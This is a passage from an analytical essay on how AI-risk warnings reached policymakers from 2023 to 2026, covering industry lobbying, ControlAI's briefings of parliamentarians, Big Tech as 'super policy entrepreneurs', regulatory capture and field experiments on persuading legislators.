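It is hard to say whether investors persuaded officials or had become officials themselves. J. D. Vance, who told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, is a former venture capitalist. So is David Sacks, whom President Trump chose as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 Sacks attacked Anthropic's motives rather than its arguments, accusing the company of stirring up fear to get regulations that suited it.

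Redefining the issue probably had more effect. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warned policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI "arms race" with China. This warning shifts the debate from product safety to national strength, and far fewer politicians are willing to be seen as weakening the country than as neglecting product safety.

The White House redefined the issue in another way. In March 2026 it published a framework that called on Congress to replace state laws with "minimally burdensome" rules. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration justified this partly by the danger from "woke" laws in Democratic states, and gives Colorado's AI act and New York's RAISE Act as examples. Colorado's law is about discrimination and New York's is about catastrophic harm. Someone who sees both laws as "woke" doesn't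 have to consider catastrophic harm separately.

The pattern was older in Europe. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by a think-tank director, cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Wei and colleagues also describe how Cédric O, a former French minister, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

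These people got some of what they wanted, because the White House dropped the subject and Congress passed nothing. But it is unclear how much they caused the fall in attention, since Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order before the super PAC had most of its money. Opponents also failed twice to get Congress to override state AI laws, even with the support of the White House, large companies and well-funded investors. Like the people who raised the alarm in 2023, they found it much easier to influence what politicians talked about than to get a bill passed.

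### 2026: the groups that had been knocking on doors

ControlAI's staff write to legislators they have never met, keep writing until somebody answers, explain over about 45 minutes why experts fear extinction, and then ask them to support the campaign publicly. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, covers the period from late 2024 to May 2025. It reports that about four in five British parliamentarians knew AI only through occasional use of a chatbot, and that a third of those she met agreed to support the campaign publicly.

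She found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" put the burden of proof on her, a stranger from a campaign group. Handing the parliamentarian the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the list of signatories worked much better. The statement proposed no policy, but two years later people with a policy to promote were using it.

By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by two members of an allied group, who declare the conflict of interest. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met the staff, about 48.5% signed. In March a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's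 help, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

That is impressive for three people, but it is less clear what the signatures show. The statement says that experts have called preventing extinction a global priority and that superintelligent AI would compromise security. It then asks Britain to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation, a Labour manifesto commitment, so a Labour MP could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. Parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting were presumably also more open to the argument than those who ignored the emails. When the government acted on AI risk that autumn, it chose an international compact and still had no bill.

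ControlAI had very little reach into government itself. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. As lgonza acknowledges, this isn't a like-for-like comparison, since ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, but the gap still matters because ministers write the bills.

In the United States the work was newer and smaller in scale. The equivalent of slightly more than one full-time person had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in over 90 offices in about nine months. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that by mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as humans, up from a handful in early 2023. It estimates that only about three would push for safety even if doing so hurt them.

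Dozens of members then called for action within three days of Coxon's posts. ControlAI's briefings may have prepared them, but it is just as possible that they were reacting to the news. Comparing the offices ControlAI had briefed with the members who spoke up in September would help test this, but even a strong match would leave some doubt, because members who already cared about AI were probably more willing to take a meeting.

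Advocates also disagree about whether to mention extinction. Those against it argue that it sounds absurd to busy officials, who may then stop listening. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a joint submission to an international consultation by around ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. They left out every specific risk, even cyberattacks, to avoid losing their readers. The author thinks this is a mistake, because officials cannot act on a danger nobody has told them about. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned an AI takeover.

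ControlAI's results show that blunt wording can succeed, although people in Parliament had told García Martínez at the start that no politician would sign anything so strongly worded. Nobody tried a milder version on a comparable set of politicians, so it is unclear whether blunt wording works better. In Congress, the bills that attracted both parties in 2026 were mostly about hacking, testing and shutdown powers, which suggests that a broker can talk about extinction to get attention while a sponsor drafts something narrower to get votes.

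The companies also remained active. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's posts, and urged them to act. OpenAI's stated strategy included lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. Meanwhile, its president was a major donor to a fund that opposed politicians who wanted strict rules.

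### Whether the companies are in every stream

A company that warns of the danger, offers the remedy and funds the politicians does not fit Kingdon's picture very well, because he thought of the streams as mostly separate until an entrepreneur joined them. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, argue that the largest technology companies now act within all three streams and across them, mainly in their own interest. A poster by Khanal and colleagues lists what the companies do in each:

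- Problem stream: they hire leading researchers, fund academic work, and affect what the press covers through their platforms and advertising.
- Policy stream: they sell technical solutions to social problems, which look feasible and cheap to governments because the companies already own the infrastructure.
- Political stream: they pay for lobbying, finance politicians, hire former officials, and influence public debate through their platforms.

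Khanal and colleagues also add a technology stream, in which the companies' control over what gets built affects the other three streams. They call ChatGPT a focusing event that sped up this concentration of power, using the term more loosely than Birkland does. DataEthics.eu's summary of the article, *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, reports another of their claims, that companies could use generative AI to spot new policy issues early and be the first to frame them.

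A follow-up paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026), calls such companies "super policy entrepreneurs", meaning that they work in every stream, at every stage from setting the agenda to evaluating the result, and in many policy subsystems at once. An oil company, by contrast, works mostly in the energy subsystem. Taeihagh had expected more clashes between governments and technology companies but saw something closer to "symbiosis", according to NUS's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*.

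This fits parts of the AI record very well, such as the role of company heads in Britain in 2023. It also explains why the same few people appear in every phase.

But being active in a stream doesn't mean controlling it, as the failed attempts to override state AI laws show. The theory also works best if the companies want the same thing, and on AI risk they often don't. Altman and Montgomery disagreed about licences in the same hearing, and OpenAI and Anthropic are younger firms that depend on larger technology companies for computing power while competing with some of them. Khanal and colleagues allow for part of this by calling the super entrepreneur an ideal type, which real companies only approximate, and by accepting that institutions and politics limit what companies achieve. But allowing for more of these limits makes the concept less useful for prediction.

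### Whether the warnings were a way to capture the rules

Licences are expensive to get, so they would hurt small rivals more than OpenAI, and many critics suspected that this was why Altman called for them in his testimony. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define it as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so even heavy lobbying is not capture if it fails.

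Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. In each, they showed a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which were important for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, control of information in nine, and campaign donations in only four.

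The experts mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The study is limited because nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI took part, the researchers chose people they could find and reach, and the table may have suggested answers to participants. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that experts worry about it, not that it changed a policy. Still, the interviews took place just after the year of alarm, when the theory that companies were scaring Congress into protecting them was popular, and few of these experts held it.

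The companies mostly lobbied against strict rules, which also suggests that they did not raise the alarm to get rules only they could afford. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private, that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, and that companies tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them.

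A critic can answer that companies might want a mild rule that makes them look responsible, but not a strict one that costs them money. That is quite plausible, and several interviewees said something like it. One thought large firms might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to match it. But this is a different charge from the original one, because it implies that companies exaggerated their support for regulation and provides very little evidence about whether they exaggerated the danger.

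### Whether persuasion works

The evidence above describes what policy entrepreneurs did but doesn't measure what effect they had. The best evidence of effect comes from experiments in which researchers choose at random who hears a message, so that people who hear it and people who don't differ beforehand only by chance.

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment on AI policy, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with an AI think tank, they emailed one of six messages to each of more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. The messages contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics. One story was about rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police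 wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, or signed up for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the control group, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, which were close enough that Schiff and Schiff treat them as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, the number would have been 128 with expert information and 134 with stories.

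*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that the ethical framing did as well as the economic one in both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did states that had not yet legislated on AI. The results are encouraging for an entrepreneur with a small budget, since an email costs almost nothing and a good anecdote is as useful as a fact sheet. However, the legislatures with the fewest staff were the hardest to reach, and they probably need the information most.

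The experiment provides little evidence about extinction risk. None of the reported stories was about catastrophe, and a story about a wrongful arrest is very different because it describes something that has already happened to a named victim. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had an opinion about AI to defend. An aide who clicks a link has given the subject a minute of attention, which is an early step towards the governmental agenda but far short of a vote.

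Experiments on other subjects provide evidence about some of the later steps. Money makes it easier to get a meeting. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often in the offices that were told the visitors were donors as in those that were not. This advantage helps the donors to Leading the Future more than it helps ControlAI.

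It is less certain that meeting legislators changes their positions. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on four real bills each, chosen at random from 16. The briefings won some support for the bills. But *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), which reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. Zelizer was working for a caucus of the legislators' colleagues, whom they may have trusted more than a lobbyist. If that is the reason for the different results, a fellow inside a legislator's office or a sympathetic colleague would be more persuasive than an outside campaigner.

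Nobody seems to have run an experiment of this kind with warnings about extinction, though it would not be difficult. A group that plans to brief every office in a legislature could start with a randomly chosen half, then compare what the two halves say and sponsor over the following months. Congress has only 535 voting members, so the experiment could not detect a small effect there, but it should detect one as large as some advocates believe exists.
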